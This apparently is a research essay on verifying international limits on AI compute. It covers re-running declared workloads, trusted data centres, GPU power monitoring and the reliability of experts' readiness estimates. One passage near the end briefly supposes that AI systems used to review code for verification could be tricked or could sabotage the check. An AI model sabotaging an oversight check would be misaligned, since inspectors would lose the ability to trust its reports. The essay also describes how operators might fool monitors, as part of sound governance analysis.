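Re-running is most convincing when the results match exactly, but even honestly declared work doesn't always give the same result twice, because chips round their results and the order of additions can change the total. For example, if a chip kept only three significant figures, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more figures, but they do enormous numbers of additions, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles at once.

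The verifier can either allow for small differences or try to eliminate them. *DiFR* (2025) takes the first approach for inference. The operator declares the model, its numerical precision and its settings for choosing words. The verifier recomputes the output with its own trusted copy of the model, scores each token and tests whether rounding alone could explain the discrepancies or whether they suggest that the operator used a different model or different settings.

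The post *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* supports the stricter approach. It reports that, across dozens of setups, repeating inference with the same settings almost always gave results identical to the last bit. Changing the setup changed the results in consistent ways, so a mismatch could also reveal that an operator had misdescribed its hardware. Cankaya and colleagues add that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software for exactly repeatable calculations in a leading commercial model, apparently with little loss of speed.

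Training is a harder case. A reader commenting on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute*, a draft posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that exact replay requires every part of the software to be repeatable, including communication between chips and data handling. Any update could break this repeatability, so operators would have to freeze all their software or keep testing it indefinitely. This objection is strong against requiring exact matches for every job, but weaker against a test that tolerates small differences.

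These results make the low end of the 1–5 year development estimate for re-running more plausible for inference than for training. That is a drawback for a treaty that limits training, although checking inference still leaves less chip time unexplained.

### Why the trusted data centre could take one year or six

A trusted centre must keep the operator's transcripts secret, but the verifier must also be sure that the centre's machines don't report a false match. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes a neutral, jointly trusted cluster as needing R&D.

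The 1–6 year range covers two routes. The faster route relies on isolated staff and strict limits on outgoing data, while the slower one relies on new AI chips that both sides trust.

The slower route looks very difficult. Many companies contribute to an AI server, and any of them could have introduced a hidden flaw. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes sabotage that changes only the chemical make-up of a chip's transistors, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. According to the paper, nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits, which are far less complicated than an AI chip. If that history is a fair guide, even six years is optimistic.

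Progress has been faster in less hostile settings. Confidential computing, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine and proves what code is running, is already on sale. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected a program together and then ran it on private data from several organisations. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that AI companies could comply within two to three years with a requirement to run inference in such protected environments. Cloud services that offer this protection already exist, but the major providers haven't built it into their AI products.

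Those examples show that the software can work when everyone accepts the manufacturer's hardware, but rival states wouldn't accept it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges that there is still a substantial, though narrowing, gap between today's commercial technology and a version that could resist a state with physical access. The two to three years in *Beyond Training* is therefore an estimate for regulating companies, and is of little use for judging the upper end of Scher and Thiergart's range.

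Cankaya recommends relying on cross-checks rather than on mutually trusted chips. The proposed facility contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All receive the same data and repeat the same work, and no result leaves the facility unless their outputs match. The result is tiny, such as a confirmation or the hashes of suspicious records. Each cluster can use ordinary AI chips controlled by a much simpler secure processor. This processor gives the chips a job's inputs but withholds the operator's claimed result, so a sabotaged chip can't just repeat it.

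The facility would sit inside the operator's own data centre, and Cankaya thinks three server racks might be enough. This is plausible because the facility would re-run only a sample of the declared work. If each check repeated one minute of work by 128 chips, a rack of 72 similar chips could do 3,200 checks in about four days.

Cankaya sets deployment within weeks or months, using parts already on sale, as a design requirement rather than a forecast. The paper is a working draft in which Cankaya asks experts to find mistakes, and it leaves open how to install the network devices securely. The two sides would also have to agree in advance on how to handle a mismatch, which could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flips a bit. Treating every fault as a violation could lead to false accusations that destroy the treaty, while excusing faults too easily would let a cheater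 pass off violations as errors.

Under this design, the faster route would require an operator to let computers controlled by a rival process its model weights, while guards watch the building and inspectors take components away for examination. Cankaya concedes that a leak of even a few bits from this facility could matter. If governments accept those conditions, a trusted centre looks possible within one or two years, because most of the components exist and the facility is small. Nobody can reliably say when chips that need no such supervision would be ready.

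### Measuring power instead

Power measurements might let a verifier check most work without re-running it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that an outsider could reliably tell training from inference from power use alone. They are more hopeful about a method in which inspectors first see the code for approved work and record how the chips behave while running it. Later readings that don't match the recording would lead to an investigation. They rate this method High, with a development time of under two years.

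Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a similar idea by measuring the electric current that a GPU draws. The monitoring program learned only from recordings of permitted activity (inference and idling), yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. When the GPU alternated between declared inference and hidden training, the program detected all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

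That false-alarm rate would be unmanageable at scale. If each chip in a data centre of 100,000 had its own monitor with the same rate, there would be about 11,000 false alarms an hour. But a forbidden run lasts for weeks on thousands of chips, so a verifier doesn't need to react within seconds. It could wait until many chips had looked suspicious for hours. This would help much less if something harmless, such as a software update, made all the chips look suspicious at once.

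Rahman (2026) trained a classifier on examples of training, inference and other work, using readings from the chips' own software. It was 98.2% accurate overall and averaged 95.2% on disguises that weren't in its training data. It did best on jobs that used several GPUs, detecting at least 99.6% of them, which is encouraging because a large training run needs thousands. But *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* points out that the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could falsify or replay them.

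Kimpson's external sensor removes that weakness, and the experiment supports the High rating for the measuring technology. The recording of permitted work is still a problem. If the operator secretly runs training while the verifier is making the recording, the monitor learns to treat training as normal. It can then miss hidden training later without raising any alarm during declared work, so the verifier would have no sign that the recording was corrupt. Inspectors would have to confirm what the chips were running during the recording, and again whenever the operator introduced a substantially different kind of work. An estimate of under two years is therefore realistic only if the operator's government lets inspectors see the code.

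## How published ratings compare, and how reliable quick expert estimates are

Most of the ratings so far come from Scher and Thiergart, including the estimate of under two years for power monitoring. Other researchers have assessed many of the same mechanisms. Some also use the labels High, Medium and Low, but with different meanings. Only Scher and Thiergart give a range of years for every entry.

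### What each scheme measures

Wasil and colleagues group ten verification methods by whose permission they need. A government can use five of them without asking anyone, including satellite images and customs records. Three need the inspected country to open its data centres, chip factories or AI companies, and two need rules for chip makers. The researchers drew the list from published work and informal interviews, and they say the process wasn't systematic. A diplomat can use the grouping to see which methods would still be available if a rival refused to cooperate. It is a poor guide to how well a method works, since a country that makes its own chips can evade the customs records entirely.

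Baker and colleagues focus more on how well a mechanism would hold up against a state determined to cheat. They compared mechanisms on effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, setup speed and cost. They also interviewed 18 experts, but asked them to point out mistakes or answer narrow technical questions rather than make separate forecasts. The strongest mechanisms form six "layers", each of which should be able to verify an agreement by itself: security features in chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Another 15 count only as supplements, because they are too limited or because a cheat could clearly get round them. These include cameras in data centres, although Scher and Thiergart rate them High. The report's summary lists unsolved research problems but doesn't estimate how many years development would take.

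Harack and colleagues rate whole agreements, first as if they started today and then after five years of serious effort. Verifying rules on data-centre computations goes from "No" to "Yes", detecting AI emergencies from "No" to "Maybe", and regulating AI-enabled weapons from "Very limited" to "Limited". The assumptions are deliberately harsh:

- Developers can spread training over many sites with little loss.
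- Algorithms may improve quickly.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- A treaty might have to cover even that secret work.

A "Yes" on these terms is more useful than one that depends on favourable conditions. But the researchers chose the five-year horizon themselves, and a "Yes" could mean two years or five. The report also has 27 authors, who don't necessarily agree with every claim in it, and a single answer doesn't show any differences between their views.

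*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates 35 measures by "technological readiness". It rates 15 High, meaning there are no technological hurdles; 12 Medium, meaning real-world use still needs significant effort; and 8 Low, meaning no working prototype exists. Low ratings make up 23% of the total, compared with 4% of the 2024 ratings, even though Scher worked on both.

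The two lists cover different measures and use different definitions. Scher and Thiergart's 2024 ratings describe how much invention remained, assuming the world badly wanted the mechanism, while Barnett and colleagues' 2025 ratings describe what already existed. For example, Scher and Thiergart rate ping-based location High, while Barnett and colleagues rate location tracking through chip hardware Low. Both ratings can be right, because engineers may know how to build something that nobody has yet built securely.

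In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester reviewed the literature and rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale based on the nine technology readiness levels (TRLs). Levels 7–9 are "currently deployable", 4–6 "near-term", 2–3 "requires R&D" and 1 "speculative". Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Some mechanisms get two ratings because the rating depends on the adversary. For example, telling training from other work is currently deployable when a cloud company cooperates, but only near-term when someone is disguising the work.

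Scher's 2026 catalogue of 28 ways to check limits on AI research ranks them by priority but gives no development times. It also addresses a much harder problem than Baker and colleagues, who set their boundary at thousands of chips. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic advances used in two leading models took less computing capacity than eight H100s, and knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. A mechanism that meets Baker and colleagues' standard could therefore be nearly useless against a small research group.

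### Three mechanisms on five scales

The table gives each scheme's ratings for inspections, bandwidth limits and secure hardware. A dash means the scheme has no separate rating for that mechanism.

| | Inspecting data centres | Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips | Secure hardware in or beside the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Needs the country's permission | – | Needs rules for chip makers |
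| Scher and Thiergart | Under 1 year | High, 1–2 years in the network; Medium, 3–5 years in the chip | Medium, 2–5 years |
| Barnett and colleagues | High | High, grouped with other data-centre controls | Low |
| Harack and colleagues | Necessary for both of their technical approaches | – | Perhaps several months beside the chip; several years inside it |
| Ansari | Currently deployable | Near-term in the network; speculative in the chip | Requires R&D |

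Inspections get the most consistent ratings because the ratings in the table mostly concern readiness, and inspections need almost no new technology. The raters differ more on how effective inspections can be. Baker and colleagues treat inspections for undeclared clusters as a supplement, since a state can hide a site well enough that inspectors don't know where to go.

Estimates of the time needed for secure hardware range from several months to five years, but they cover different devices. Harack and colleagues estimate several months to design, build and deploy simple devices that sit outside the AI chip and don't need the most advanced factories. They say this is the least time that might be enough, and elsewhere acknowledge many unanswered questions about the difficulty, cost and time of using such devices at scale. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to five years for a more capable device,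 which inspectors could attach to existing chips or suppliers could add to new ones on their way to data centres. Baker and colleagues say the strongest network taps would require companies to redesign proprietary parts next to the AI chip.

The raters relied on different evidence for bandwidth limits. Ansari calls limits inside the chip speculative because no such chips exist. Scher and Thiergart estimated that they would take three to five years to develop, based partly on an industry expert's view. Ansari also says the literature has no quantitative analysis of which limit would stop frontier training while allowing legitimate high-performance computing. Scher and Thiergart had already calculated a limit for text generation, which fills part of that gap. Barnett and colleagues gave a single rating of High to a group of controls that includes bandwidth limits, remote off-switches and recognising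 training from outside measurements. Scher and Thiergart doubt that outside measurements would work against a state, so one grade can't be accurate for the whole group.

### Why agreement between raters counts for less than it seems

Several of these ratings come from the same small group of people. Scher co-wrote the 2024 ratings and the 2025 grades, compiled the 2026 catalogue and is one of Harack's co-authors. Barnett co-wrote the paper with Wasil. Scher and Thiergart thank Baker, Harack, Barnett, Abecassis and Petrie for discussion or feedback. Onni Aarne helped write the main papers on location checks, secure chips and FlexHEGs, and also worked on Harack's report.

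Ansari worked separately but relied on the others' judgments, citing Barnett's High rating for inspections and Wasil and colleagues' view that inspections need some research but no breakthrough. The three sources' apparent agreement that inspections are ready does not come from independent judgments, because Barnett contributed to two of the sources and the third cites both.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* raters make errors of similar size, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two raters' errors, the average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average of this many independent raters:

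n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five raters with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2, independent raters, so asking five such people is hardly better than asking one. The 0.8 is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. People in a small field may also agree because they have all understood the problem correctly.

Ansari reaches a total of "6 to 8+ years" by adding two periods: 18 months to four years of development, taken from the CNAS report on secure chips, and another four years for the chips to spread, which Ansari attributes to the same report. Ansari then applies both periods to all four of the paper's priority mechanisms, even though much of the remaining work on one of them, proof-of-training (in which a developer proves how it trained a model), is on protocols rather than circuits.

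Ansari compares the total of six to eight years with the time left before chip manufacturing becomes too widespread to control, which the paper puts at about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. Counting from the paper's publication in April 2026, the work would finish between 2032 and 2034, which is barely in time or too late in the pessimistic case. But that total includes four years for chip turnover, an assumption taken from earlier work that is about right only if nearly all of the world's computing power must be covered. If covering half is enough, the earlier total of two and a half to five years applies, and the work would finish between late 2028 and early 2031, before even the pessimistic date.

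### How experts' schedules usually turn out

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. Even if everything went as badly as possible, they expected to take an average of 49 days. About 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

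Students were still too optimistic when they attached probabilities to their estimates. *It's About Time* (1995), by the same three researchers, describes students who gave dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish a project. Only 13%, 19% and 45% of them, respectively, finished by those dates.

Student projects are a weak guide to chip security because they involve one person and a few weeks. A more relevant result from the 1994 experiments is that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. Petrie and Aarne were judging a design they had developed themselves when they estimated two to four years for a FlexHEG retrofit, so this bias could well apply to them. Scher and Thiergart were mostly rating other people's designs, which gives some protection against the bias, but they got much of their information from the designers and could have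 adopted the designers' optimism.

Software projects are a closer match for classifiers, re-running and compute accounting. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) found that 60–80% of projects exceeded their planned effort or schedule, and that the average overrun in effort was 30–40%. If schedules also slipped by 35%, an estimate of one to two years would become roughly 1.4 to 2.7 years. Security testing could add more time, because verification software, unlike ordinary software, has to withstand a hostile state.

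Planners of large projects often compare a new plan with the results of a reference class, a set of similar past projects. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) draws on a database of more than 16,000 projects, of which only 8.5% met both their budget and schedule. The average cost overrun was 1% for solar power, 73% for information technology and 120% for nuclear power stations. Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute much of the difference to repetition, because a solar farm consists of many identical panels, while a nuclear station is close to a one-off.

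These figures are only a loose guide to verification. The database contains many construction projects, whose promoters may give low estimates to win approval, and a cost overrun isn't the same as a delay. The point about repetition is still useful, because fitting an identical device to 2.5 million servers gives technicians plenty of practice, so that stage should be fairly predictable once the device works. A data centre that two rivals both trust would be the first of its kind, so its schedule is much less certain.

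Weapons programmes are probably the closest comparison for secure hardware, because their products have to withstand a capable enemy and the programmes already have money and official support when development begins. In *Defense Acquisitions* (2006), GAO reported that development costs had grown by an average of 4.8% in programmes that started with mature technology and 34.9% in those that didn't. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2008), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk, and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, found that spacecraft programmes also had larger average delays when they started with less mature technology. If verification follows this pattern, the estimates for tamper-proof enclosures and on-chip metering are the most likely to be too short.

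These are mostly peacetime projects, whereas the 2024 ratings assume an emergency. The Covid-19 vaccines show that a crash programme can beat expert expectations. In March 2020 Anthony Fauci, a leading American infectious-disease official, said a vaccine would take a year to a year and a half. The United States authorised one that December. Scientists had already spent years on the underlying technology, and manufacturers began production before the trials had finished. A reference class built from famous successes like this one would probably be too optimistic, because crash programmes that fail attract less attention. The deadlines set after September 11 had mixed results.

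### Why conditional estimates are hard to score

Scher and Thiergart estimate that ping-based location would take two to four years if governments became as committed as the United States was after September 11. Nobody can compare the estimate with a result unless governments become that committed.

Events can still provide some evidence, but mainly that an estimate was too pessimistic. If companies finish a mechanism in one year without strong political will, an estimate of two to four years that assumed such will was too long, since extra commitment shouldn't slow the work down. If ten years pass without the mechanism, the estimate may still have been right, because the political will may have been missing. Overly optimistic estimates are therefore much harder to detect, and the research on schedules suggests that they are more common.

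The same applies to Harack and colleagues' forecast, which depends on five years of "serious effort". If there are rules in 2030 that nobody can verify, the researchers could fairly say that governments never made the effort. That claim would be harder to assess if governments had spent a moderate amount, because neither "serious effort" nor "similar to the U.S. response to 9/11" has a defined threshold.

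Estimates are easier to test when they assume a smaller project. For example, a rater could estimate the chance that a team of ten with $5 million would build an enclosure that survives three months of attacks by an outside laboratory. A funder could pay for that experiment without waiting for a treaty. The result would show whether the rater tends to be right about this kind of engineering, though not how fast a crash programme would be.

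Estimates in person-years help for the same reason. Petrie and Aarne's tasks add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, so an observer can compare that total with the work funders have paid for. This comparison also has limits, because ninety engineers couldn't necessarily finish in one year. Some tests have to wait for others, and a factory needs months to make a chip regardless of how many engineers are on the project.

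### Why a readiness level is not a schedule

A TRL records what engineers have already demonstrated. It ranks mechanisms by maturity, but the steps between levels take different amounts of time. Going from level 3 to level 4 might take a laboratory three months, while going from level 8 to level 9 might mean waiting years for a new generation of chips. The number of levels a mechanism has left therefore doesn't show how long it will take to reach level 9.

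Ansari's "near-term" step groups measures with different development times. It includes chip registries, which Scher and Thiergart think would take under a year, and software-based location checks, which they think would take two to four years if the checks have to resist a state. Both may be at level 4–6, but a registry mostly needs laws and administrative staff, while the location checks may need better protection for the keys inside millions of chips.

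A technology's level also depends on what it is used for. Confidential computing is already sold commercially, and could reasonably count as level 9 for cloud customers who want to keep their data private. Ansari rates the version needed for governance "requires R&D", because the owner of the chips might be the attacker. A planner who saw only the commercial rating would wrongly conclude that no work remained. Baker and colleagues give reason for caution even about the commercial version, reporting that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing technologies in 2024 alone.

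The scale also can't show whether a design will ever work. Two enclosures might both be at level 5 even though one needs only a few more routine tests and the other depends on a material that will never conduct enough heat. A useful schedule would list the remaining tasks, how long each should take and the chance that one of them proves impossible.

### Will AI shorten the research?

AI could speed up development, which would make all of these estimates too long. The best evidence from 2026 that AI can speed up technical work is METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. In his June 2026 catalogue, Scher writes that humans remain important in AI research but that the balance is likely to shift substantially toward AI within several years.

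The evidence comes from AI research, where a program can often test an idea within hours. Writing an inference classifier or a system for re-running declared work is quite similar to that research. Designing an enclosure is less similar, because testing one means building it, heating it and trying to drill through it. Part of Anthropic's speed-up may also have come from extra chips, as Tadepalli suspects.

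Suppose a project needs D months of design and programming, which AI makes k times faster, and P months of physical work and installation, which it doesn't affect. If the two follow one another, the total is:

D ÷ k + P

The next table uses illustrative figures that fall within the earlier ranges. The new chip takes 24 months to design and 21 months to manufacture, test and install in large enough numbers to supply half of computing power. The retrofit takes 12 months to design and 18 to test, produce and fit. The software tool takes 15 months to program and 3 to install.

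| | Without AI's help | Design twice as fast | Design ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chip | 45 months | 33 months | 23 months |
| Retrofit | 30 months | 24 months | 19 months |
| Software tool | 18 months | 10.5 months | 4.5 months |

Even a tenfold speed-up cuts the time for the new chip by only about half, but the time for the software by three-quarters. AI would therefore increase the advantage of mechanisms that work on existing chips. AI might also shorten turnover indirectly by increasing demand for chips. If total computing power grew fourfold a year instead of 2.5-fold, new chips would supply half of it after six months instead of nine. An agreement that restricted chip production would lengthen turnover.

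Faster research doesn't necessarily help verifiers keep up. If AI doubles the speed of both chip design and AI development, the new chip arrives after 33 months instead of 45. But AI advances as far in those 33 months as it would have in 66 at the old pace, so the technology to be checked is more advanced by the time the chip is ready. By the same calculation, the software tool would arrive after the equivalent of 21 months of progress instead of 18, so it would almost keep pace.

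AI could also help people cheat, for example by looking for flaws in a secure processor or designing a training method that needs less bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to build mechanisms that resist highly capable AI. Verifiers who use AI also have to trust it. Scher's catalogue lists AI systems that review a developer's code for forbidden research as a high priority, but inspectors would need to know that nobody could trick these systems and that the systems weren't sabotaging the check. If an AI system designed the verification device, a rival government might insist on examining the device for longer, which would use up some of the time saved.

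### What quick estimates are good for

Scher and Thiergart's appendix has 108 entries. A thorough version would take one specialist nine years, at a month per entry. The quick version took far less time and was available when almost nobody else had put numbers on these mechanisms. Because it gives specific figures, critics can correct any they think are wrong.

Quick estimates can also put mechanisms in the right order even when the numbers are wrong. If everything took twice as long as expected, inspections rated at under a year would take up to two years, and secure new chips would take four to ten years. A government would still begin with inspections and would have a stronger reason to fund the chips early. The evidence on immature technology supports the same choices, because the slowest mechanisms probably also have the most optimistic estimates.

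The schemes agree fairly well on what has to start early. Scher and Thiergart's list includes FlexHEGs, trusted data centres and the tracking of existing chips. Barnett and colleagues single out hardware-enabled mechanisms and chip tracking, and warn that tracking will get harder if governments delay. Baker and colleagues name trusted clusters and tamper-proof enclosures among the open problems. These lists aren't independent, but the expense of acting on them is small compared with the damage from starting five years late.

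Quick estimates are much less suitable for setting a treaty's deadlines. If a government agreed to give up its own inspectors in three years because it assumed secure chips would replace them, it would be relying on an estimate made with low confidence.

### What a better estimate would contain

Raters could fix many of these problems without much more work. The next table shows an example entry for a retrofit that checks where chips are. All the figures are invented.

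| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | $50 million a year for four years, with sample chips available from the start |
| Adversary | A state that holds the chips and will spend $1 billion, but admits inspectors twice a year |
| Chance of ever meeting the standard | 80% |
| R&D time, if it succeeds | 50% chance within 2 years, 90% within 4 |
| Time to produce and fit devices for half of known chips | 50% chance within 1 further year, 90% within 2 |
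| Reference class | Earlier secure payment terminals and encryption devices, with their planned and actual times |
| Raters | Five people from different organisations, including two who build such devices and one who breaks them |
| Next revision | In six months, with the old figures left in place |

The separate chance of failure considerably lowers the probability that R&D finishes on time. The probability is 80% of 50%, or 40%, within two years and 80% of 90%, or 72%, within four. A bare range of "2–4 years" would not show that the team had a 28% chance of missing the later date.

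Separate figures for R&D and fitting also show which kind of help would save the most time. More engineers might shorten R&D, while fitting depends on factories, technicians and access to data centres. If a treaty restricted chip production or a rival refused entry to its data centres, the raters could revise one figure and keep the rest.

The raters should write down their figures before they see each other's. They can then discuss and revise them, but the first figures show how much they disagreed. Including someone who breaks secure hardware for a living would be particularly useful. One specialist told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module (a chip or part of a chip reserved for security functions) they had got hold of.

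If raters give probabilities, readers can check their accuracy over time. When a rater gives many milestones an 80% chance, about 80% of them should happen. This check requires short-term milestones whose conditions somebody will meet, such as a funded prototype or a public attempt to extract a key. A rater who is regularly too optimistic about these milestones is probably too optimistic about the five-year figures as well, so readers can adjust those figures.

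Each revision should include its date and the reason for it. The AI Futures Project does this for its forecasts of AI progress, so readers can see how far its dates moved in less than three months and what evidence prompted the changes. The estimate for ping-based location could be revised, for example, because it predates Nvidia's monitoring tool. The revised entry could give one development time for checks that catch smugglers and another for checks that withstand a state's attempts to evade them. Nvidia's tool would probably shorten only the first.
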